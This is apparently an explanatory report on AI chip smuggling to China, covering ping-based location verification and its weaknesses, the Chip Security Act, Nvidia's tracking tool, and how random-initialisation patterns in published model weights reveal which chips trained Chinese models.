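| Method with ore | Nearest chip case | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a genuine tag on ore from another mine | Alleged transfer of serial-number stickers to dummy servers | Close |
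| Mixing smuggled and legal ore | Restricted chips inside larger university contracts | Weak |
| Relabelling ore across a border | Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia; the alleged shell buyer in the Super Micro case | Close |
| Inflating a compliant mine's output | No documented case | None |
| Capturing local inspectors | No documented case | None |
| Changing the name or certifier | Megaspeed's purchases from a company linked to a blacklisted server maker | Partial |

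Ore smugglers use false tags to hide where the ore came from, while chip smugglers use stickers to hide where the servers went. A false tag has to go undetected only until the smelter melts the ore. A diverted server has to seem present at its declared address for as long as anyone might look for it, which would explain why smugglers would use dummies. This gives chip inspectors an advantage, since they can return a year later and ask to see the machines running.

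Mixing works less well for chips because a restricted chip in a large order remains a separate object, and an inspector who opens the server can still find it.

There is no known case of a data centre inflating its output, perhaps only because data centres have had little reason to do so. A high estimate earns a mine extra tags, but data centres have rarely had to prove that their own chips did the work they claim. A scheme that required such proof would tempt them to inflate their output too. The Super Micro allegations involve deceiving inspectors, not bribing them.

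It is uncertain whether the chip trade has a parallel to the Rwandan exporters who reappeared under new names after a suspension. The US blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, and Megaspeed later bought equipment from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. Those ties don't prove that anyone used Aivres to avoid the blacklist, and Nvidia says it is completing its checks on Aivres and doesn't plan to sell to it. Megaspeed changed its own name and owner in 2023, but it doesn't fit the pattern because it did so before the US investigation began.

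A company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one remotely. A rented Blackwell chip in Malaysia can have accurate papers, a lawful owner and a known address while it trains a model for such a company, which then downloads the weights. Mining has no close counterpart to this, because tantalum has to end up in the phone even if a distant smelter processes the ore.

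## Can a chip's location be verified after it is sold?

An inspector can visit a data centre to see whether its chips are still there, but visiting every site that holds exported chips would take many inspectors, so researchers have looked for ways to check from a distance. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Congress may soon tell the Commerce Department to require such checks, or weaker ones, on AI chips sold abroad.

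### Timing a reply

Before a verifier can check a chip's location, the chip needs a secret key for signing messages, and the verifier needs the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The verifier also needs servers, usually called landmarks, at known locations.

1. A landmark picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
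3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The landmark repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply. Busy networks can slow a signal but can't speed it up, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record a reply while the chip was in the right place and replay it after moving the chip.

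If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, so a signal between them takes at least 26 ms to go there and back.

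Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore.

| Fastest reply | Greatest distance over fibre | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in or near Singapore, as declared |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It may not be in Johor, but it isn't in China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Shenzhen is just possible |
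| 40 ms | 4,000 km | It could be in much of China, or in Johor on a slow connection |

In practice the chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 ms, a chip in Johor might answer in 6 ms, and the verifier could conclude only that it is within 600 km, which still rules out China. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only if it was sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

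The minimum round-trip time also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the minimum for Singapore to Shenzhen to a little over 17 ms. A cautious verifier would use this lower minimum.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing a chip's reply, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS put the precision of timing a reply at between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the method and the conditions.

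### Why a chip can seem farther away but not closer

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen might put a small computer in Johor to reply in the chip's place. The computer can receive the landmark's number quickly, but it can't sign the number without the chip's key. It has to send the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least as long as if the landmark had contacted the chip directly. The chip can't sign in advance either, because nobody knows the number until the landmark sends it.

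A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, but the cause could also be a bad connection or an owner who doesn't want to reveal the location, since the owner can easily hold the reply before sending it.

IAPS distinguished between checking that a chip is not in a restricted country and finding a chip that could be anywhere. A regulator enforcing an export ban needs only the first check, for which a fast reply from a suitable landmark is enough. The second is much harder because the verifier has to estimate the chip's distance from several landmarks and see where the estimates meet, and an owner can shift the result by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS thought the first check was worth adding to chips as soon as possible but considered the second unready.

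Even the simpler check can fail if the verifier relies on typical internet speeds instead of physical limits, because ordinary traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Suppose that replies from Shenzhen normally reach Singapore in 45 ms, and that the verifier accepts anything under 35 ms as coming from outside China. A smuggler in Shenzhen who leased "dark fibre" (a private line with no other traffic on it), which IAPS names as a weakness, might manage 30 ms and pass. A cut-off based on the speed of light closes this gap, but honest owners with slow connections would then fail more often unless the verifier put landmarks closer to them.

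Landmarks near a border have to be even closer to the chips. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the chip's reply arrived over fibre within about 1.4 ms, including the time to sign. Landmarks also need protection, because if someone secretly moved one from Vietnam to southern China, chips near it would seem to be in Vietnam. The other landmarks could check for this by timing its replies.

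### If the key leaves the chip

This works only if the secret key stays in the chip. If a smuggler copies the key, a cheap computer in Johor, Malaysia, can sign for a chip in Shenzhen without contacting it. The reply is fast and the signature is valid, so the verifier concludes that the chip is in Malaysia. One computer could hold the keys of thousands of chips.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to the hardware may be able to extract these keys. A smuggler would have that access for years. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their early method re-identified chips up to 100% of the time in small-scale tests. It would have to stay reliable across hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, and return answers quickly enough for the response time to limit how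 far away the chip could be.

Extracting a key from inside a chip is still much harder than moving a serial-number sticker or a coltan tag from one object to another. Smugglers allegedly moved stickers in the Super Micro case, but a dummy server with a real sticker can't answer a ping.

### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is the fullest assessment of the options. They judged each method on four criteria: whether someone else can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating, and whether regulators can repeat it over the chip's life. Feldgoise described the five types of method in an interview with Tavenner.

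- Physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre.
- Mail-in inspections.
- Video inspections.
- Inventory management tools, which keep track of a company's equipment.
- Geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, methods that infer a chip's place from the networks it connects to, and pings.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability as well.

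To choose between the remaining two methods, pings and inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible, because every inspection needs people on site, whereas a landmark can check another chip at almost no extra cost. The advantage of pings should grow as companies install more chips.

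A simulation can only compare the methods under its designers' assumptions, and nobody knows how many smugglers could copy keys. But a result that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers. CSET recommends that inspectors follow up the leads that pings produce, because they can't tell from a late or missing reply alone what caused it.

CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. One is their limited precision. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another in the same city. Feldgoise also says nobody can know how much smuggling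 the extra cost would deter.

A smuggled chip's new owner can also cut it off from the landmarks and go on using it. The verifier will notice only if it knows that the chip exists and expects a response from it. IAPS recommended a central registry of chips, with their owners and declared locations, partly for this reason. CSET wants one body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

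A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. If 2% of a million exported chips were broken, in storage or switched off on a given day, 20,000 would not respond, as many as Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. The number would fall over the following weeks as honest owners reconnected their machines, and inspectors could concentrate on sites where whole racks had stopped responding. But unless the rules require owners to explain why a chip isn't responding, a smuggler can avoid the check by disconnecting the chip.

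The two studies also differ on cost. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS figure probably leaves out much of what a working system would need, such as staff to investigate leads. Even so, the cost is small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over 100,000 chips, $1 million is $10 per chip, while Chinese universities paid about $30,000 for a smuggled one. A system that cost fifty times the IAPS estimate would still add less than 2% to that price.

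### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programme that will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the tool. It is free, and Nvidia now presents it as a way to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had reportedly already taken a smaller step in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

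A tool for checking where chips are already exists and covers more than 100,000 of them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications to assess whether the chips are where they should be, which is close to a ping check. Nvidia has given no date for its new requirement that these providers track their chips.

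The tool has two weaknesses as an anti-smuggling measure. The first is its limited coverage, since it monitors far fewer chips than the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took into China in two years. The requirement to install it applies to companies that Nvidia knows as cloud providers, but the alleged buyer in the Super Micro case was a shell company. Such a buyer wouldn't install the software, and Nvidia would need a registry to notice that it hadn't.

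The second problem is that Nvidia would be checking its own customers, and it loses sales when it finds a diversion. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. ITSCI has a similar problem in Rwanda, where it keeps the records of its own tags.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. The original bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on the most powerful chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these mechanisms might include regular check-ins with a server, and exporters would also have had to report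 credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. A security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The bill lists about four options, including ping-based verification and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved address. The Commerce Department decides which to require and needs to choose only one. It would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement on chips that companies export or resell abroad.

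This discretion is the most important feature of the bill. The Commerce Department could require signed replies to random challenges, which smugglers would find hard to fake, or it could accept an inventory, a list kept by the owner. CSET found that inventory tools aren't secure enough, and Rwanda's coltan logbooks show that a record can be complete and still false. CSET favours flexibility at first so that companies can test different methods, but only methods that meet its four criteria. The committee's text qualifies "reliable verification" with "to the maximum extent practicable".

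The text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Read literally, this could exclude a method that matures a year later, such as hardware fingerprints. The duty applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that a Malaysian data centre already owns may not be covered unless the owner sells it. The EU's exemption for old stocks of Russian diamonds left a similar gap.

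Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, considers the one-year deadline far too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a year after Kimi K2. The department could act before the deadline, and Nvidia's software suggests that at least basic location verification would take less than a year to build.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures aimed at China. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The chip measures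 still needed the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled it on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress hadn't released the combined text, so the final wording could still differ from the committee's. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law if it stays in the bill.

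### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The chip industry has opposed the bill on both grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster says Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

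Foster wants the bill to pass, and only his side of the conversation is public. But the other evidence supports what he says about the basic technology. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas customers to use a tool that measures delay. Calling the technology "untested" is still partly fair, because a demonstration with a willing customer doesn't show how the system would perform against a smuggler who has had six months to work on the chip.

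*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, made a broader objection to the original bill. It argued that the proposal didn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips, and that clear multilateral standards no longer existed to support it. The objection about standards is serious for any registry, because a registry has to follow a chip through resales in countries where American officials can't compel anyone to report them.

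Nvidia's position on security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The concern is reasonable in principle, because any feature that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and a registry of the world's AI chips and their locations would be useful to a spy or saboteur. Foreign buyers may also hesitate to rely on equipment that reports to American servers, and could turn to Chinese suppliers.

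In a ping check, the chip only has to sign a random number. The check doesn't need access to the customer's data or the power to stop the chip, and it reveals a rough distance instead of an exact address. IAPS stressed that owners would use the feature to make verifiable claims about their chips, not to let governments watch them at will. But IAPS also discussed "region locking" in the same study, which would disable or slow a chip that couldn't prove where it was. Customers therefore have some basis for worrying that a location check might later become a kill switch.

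CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, answers the industry's objection in *The Chip Security Act*, which says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This prevents the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, though a manufacturer could still add one. A ban on backdoors and kill switches would answer the objection better.

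Some data centres can't take part in ping checks because their owners keep them disconnected from the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these. Verification at the most secretive sites would then depend entirely on inspections.

### Inspections that owners can see coming

The bill's phrase "periodic on-site audits" worries Rehman because it doesn't require the audits to be a surprise. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move incriminating equipment out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits.

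If chips had been smuggled away, their owner would usually want to bring hardware in before an inspection rather than take it out, because empty racks would be incriminating. The owner could install dummy servers, like those in the Super Micro allegations, or borrow real chips from another company. If inspectors visited three sites in different months, the same thousand chips might be moved from one to the next and counted as three thousand.

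Unannounced visits make it harder to fool an inspector with dummy or borrowed chips, and so does checking the chips' identity. The inspector can turn on a sample of machines and ask each chip to sign a random number. A dummy can't answer, and a borrowed chip has the wrong key. The signature also protects against a bribed or careless inspector, since someone else can check it later. The committee's wording would let the Commerce Department require both measures, because a surprise visit can still be periodic, but the quoted clause doesn't oblige it to. Pings also have an advantage here. A landmark can send them at random moments every day, and 26 milliseconds is too short to bring chips back from Shenzhen.

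### What a known location leaves open

If the key is secure, a fast reply shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance of a landmark at that moment. For a compute provenance claim, this establishes the chip's identity and the part of custody that concerns location. It doesn't show who owns the chip or who is paying to use it, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check. The Commerce Department's November rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it will help apply worldwide, cover such rentals separately.

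A ping also doesn't show what the chip is doing, because the signature looks the same whatever program is running. IAPS suggested that regulators could look for large clusters of chips in one region, which might indicate training and give a rough idea of how large a model the owner could train. This estimate is useful as an upper limit, because the number of chips limits how much computation they can do in a given time. The owner may have used much less of that capacity, or divided it among several customers.

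Pings also provide no information about chips outside the system. The Chinese-made processors that Meituan reportedly used for LongCat-2.0 wouldn't respond to an American landmark server, and older or smuggled chips might not either.

In the dispute over Kimi K3, if the GB300 servers in Thailand had answered a nearby landmark every hour, Michael Kratsios could have published proof that they were there, but not that Moonshot had trained the model on them.

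## What do a model's weights reveal about the chips that made it?

Checking a chip's location requires its owner's cooperation, but anyone who downloads a model's published weights can search them for signs of the hardware that trained the model. The nonprofit Unemployment Labs did this in November 2026, without needing leaks or informants. In its report, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwells but had published no technical evidence.

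### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, a program sets the model's weights to numbers that look random. These numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, has a generator called Philox for this.

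A chip fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread generates its own sequence of numbers from the seed, and the threads take turns filling the positions. The table shows where the numbers land on a chip with three threads and on one with four, with thread A's numbers labeled A1, A2, A3 and so on, and likewise for threads B, C and D.

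| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 |

Both chips used the same seed, and A2 is the same number in both rows. But it is in position 4 on one chip and position 5 on the other, and the rows agree only in the first three positions. Someone who knew the seed could therefore work out the number of threads from the order of the numbers.

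Real chips use far more threads. Nvidia groups them into processing units called streaming multiprocessors. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per unit when it fills a large enough block of weights, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026).

| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 SXM, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 148 | 303,104 |
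| Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | 152 | 311,296 |

If a block holds 100 million weights, an H100 and a B200 with the same seed would produce the same values only in the first 270,336 positions, or about 0.3% of the block.

Training changes most of a model's starting weights but leaves some almost untouched. A language model has a row of weights for each token it can read, and developers often reserve a few rows for tokens that never occur in the training text, so training barely changes those rows. The other weights keep what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, which is too faint to detect in a single weight but can be detected across millions. The starting values also make an untrained model favour some tokens over others, and that bias stays measurable throughout training.

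### Searching for the seed

Outsiders usually know neither the seed nor the number of threads, so DePue had to find both at once.

1. The search tries a seed and a thread count, generates the starting weights they would have produced, and compares them with the published weights.
2. It repeats this for about 6 trillion combinations and keeps the one that matches best.
3. DePue then tests that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search didn't use.
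4. For two models, DePue also generated the starting weights on physical chips.

The third step guards against the common mistake of accepting a chance match. A search through trillions of combinations will always find one that fits its own data unusually well, even if the data are pure noise. But only a correct seed and thread count should also predict weights that the search didn't use.

Unemployment Labs measures the strength of a match in sigmas, or standard deviations from the average result of chance. The correlation between *n* pairs of unrelated numbers will be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so a correlation of *r* is about *r*√*n* sigmas above chance. Faint traces in trained weights can therefore add up to strong evidence when there are enough pairs to compare. A correlation of 0.05 is too weak to mean anything in 100 pairs (0.5 sigma), but in a million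 pairs it is 50 sigmas.

Unemployment Labs expects the best chance match in 6 trillion tries to reach about 8 sigma. That is slightly cautious, since the best of 6 trillion unrelated tries on a normal distribution would usually be a little over 7. The best readings for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and no test in the report falls below 20, so chance can't explain the matches. But sigma only measures how unlikely a match is to occur by chance. If another kind of chip produced the same layout, even a reading of 1,385 would not show it.

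Philox doesn't seem to protect its seeds very well either. Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, found practical, low-effort attacks on it, so recovering a seed may not require trying trillions of combinations.

### Tests on real chips and known models

The most direct evidence comes from tests on physical chips, which Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on a Russian security news site. DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were identical in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training. Thirteen is few, but each row of a large model contains thousands of weights.

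The test of a model's weights has an advantage over the chemical test for ore, which needs reference samples from the declared mine. Anyone who can rent a B300 chip can make a fresh reference sample for the weights test.

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the disclosure every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights have the 152-unit layout. A perfect score on 24 models is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Because these developers had chosen to disclose their chips, the score doesn't show how well the method would work on a model whose developer was trying to hide them.

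### Results by developer

All four developers seem to have moved from Hopper to Blackwell, at different times.

| Developer | Latest model with a Hopper layout | Models with a Blackwell layout | Processing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
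| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models probably came from only five separate initializations, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training.

Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, has a mixed reading. Moonshot built it on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. This suggests that Moonshot had access to both Blackwell layouts by the summer of 2026. When a developer continues training an older model, most of the weights still carry the layout of the chips first used to train it, even if the later training runs on different chips. A Hopper reading therefore doesn't rule out that the developer also used Blackwells.

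The newest models that DePue could read from other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, all have Hopper layouts. These companies may well have had no Blackwells, or they could have had some and used them for later training, experiments or answering customers' queries.

The method also can't tell which type of Hopper trained a model, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132 units. It therefore can't check Moonshot's statement that it trained Kimi K2 on H800s. A model trained on smuggled H100s would give the same reading as one trained on lawfully acquired H800s. The type matters less for Blackwells, because all four types need a US licence for export to China and nobody has reported such a licence.

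DePue found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This is only weak support for the company's claim that it trained the model entirely on other chips, because the search could have missed a trace. Antipov notes that the absence of a fingerprint can't show which hardware a developer used later.

The result for DeepSeek partly supports a US official who told Reuters in February that the company had used Blackwells and would remove the technical indicators. This indicator is present in both versions of V4, whether or not DeepSeek tried to remove such evidence.

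### Could the chips have come from AMD?

The search identifies a thread count, which other companies' chips can produce as well as Nvidia's. An operator can configure the MI300X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue confirmed that an MI300X configured this way reproduces the Blackwell layouts.

To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, DePue used a calculation that they perform slightly differently, which gives a few starting weights different values. DePue compared 377 such values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. Small changes during training could explain the other 14, which matched neither. If AMD chips had created the weights, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result.

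The same comparison could not rule out AMD chips for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. K3's match on a physical GB200 confirms the layout but doesn't exclude AMD, because a specially configured MI300X produces the same one. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* therefore goes too far in describing the traces as consistent "only" with Blackwell. An AMD explanation wouldn't help the developers much, though, since the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

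### From starting weights to a training run

The layout is evidence about the chips that created the starting weights. Creating them is quick, while the training that follows takes months, and a developer could use a different cluster for each. Unemployment Labs says its findings support the inference that Blackwells were also used for the training but don't prove it. Some news outlets dropped this distinction. Tom's Hardware, in the headline of *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, says the method identifies the chips used for training.

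The inference is still a good one, because a training program normally creates the weights when it starts, on the machines that will train them, and moving to a different type of chip afterwards takes extra work. The 24 known cases also support it. The method identifies the chips that created the starting weights, while developers' disclosures are mostly about the chips that did the training, and the two matched every time. If developers often switched chips in between, there should have been some mismatches among the 24.

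A model's weights can leave doubt about which chips trained it, as Kimi K3's do. K3's 152-unit layout fits the White House's allegation that Moonshot had GB300s. H200s have 132 units, so the layout doesn't fit the simplest reading of what Bloomberg's sources said, that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 H200s from Alibaba's cloud. But the two accounts could both be right if Moonshot started the model on GB300s and did much of the training on H200s. The weights make this less likely but don't rule it out.

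The weights are evidence against one possible source, the servers that Moonshot allegedly rented in Qingyang. Those servers contain B300s, which have 148 units, so they are unlikely to have created K3's starting weights even if the financing papers are accurate.

The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. Ferreira reported that, according to US officials, Moonshot had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. K3's layout is consistent with either. Finding enough chips abroad would not have been hard. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, about a hundred times as many as K3 probably needed.

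For the same reason, the traces don't show that anyone broke the law. All six models came out before the American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwells abroad without a licence. A prosecutor would still need shipping records, contracts or witnesses.

A developer who knows about the test could avoid leaving the trace, so the method is most useful for models finished before DePue published it.

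### How many chips did each run need?

Unemployment Labs also estimated the size of each cluster, on the assumption that the chips that created the weights did the training. It divided the operations in the training run by the work one chip could do in the time available:

*N* = 6 × *A* × *D* / (0.35 × *S* × *t*)

Here *N* is the number of chips, *A* the number of active parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *S* the chip's rated speed in operations per second, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. We assume each chip achieves 35% of its rated speed.

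| Model, largest run first | Fewest Blackwells | Best estimate | Most Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The ranges are wide because several of the inputs are guesses. DeepSeek disclosed how many tokens it used, but DePue had to estimate the number for the other developers' models, according to Emergent. The length of the run is also an assumption, two to three months for most of the models, and a run twice as long would have needed half as many chips. The same arithmetic came close to the number of chips DeepSeek disclosed for V3, but that is only one case, and DeepSeek had published the inputs.

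Antipov gives higher figures from the same investigation, about 4,500 chips for K3 and 12,000 for all five runs. The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. DePue may have revised the numbers. Antipov's figure for K3 is still within the table's range, which shows how uncertain the best estimates are.

The cost estimates are rougher still. The Wall Street Journal reported that installing about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance would cost more than $2.5 billion, which works out to roughly $70,000 per chip. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together would cost more than half a billion dollars. A developer that rented its chips would have paid much less. Unemployment Labs adds that the developers' total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions, but the weights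 provide no direct evidence of that because they contain no trace of experiments or unreleased models.

### Responses from companies and analysts

DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November, four days after publication. The results for the two models with physical matches shouldn't be difficult to replicate, because the seeds are known and the chips can be rented. The statistical search, which is the only evidence for the other four models, would take more work to reproduce.

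The companies' public statements are about smuggling in general, not the traces in the weights. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", while DeepSeek didn't respond, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in testimony to the US Senate that smuggled chips were still reaching China, according to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026). His testimony makes DePue's findings easier to believe but doesn't confirm them for any particular model.

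Independent analysts had come to similar conclusions from other evidence. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said shortly before the report came out that Chinese companies were still training models on Nvidia's most advanced chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about 750,000 chips. The five training runs would have needed about 1% of them, so a shortage of chips is no reason to doubt the findings.

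### Clues in a model's answers

Hardware can also leave traces in a model's outputs. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Different chips and programs split large sums in different ways, so their results differ slightly.

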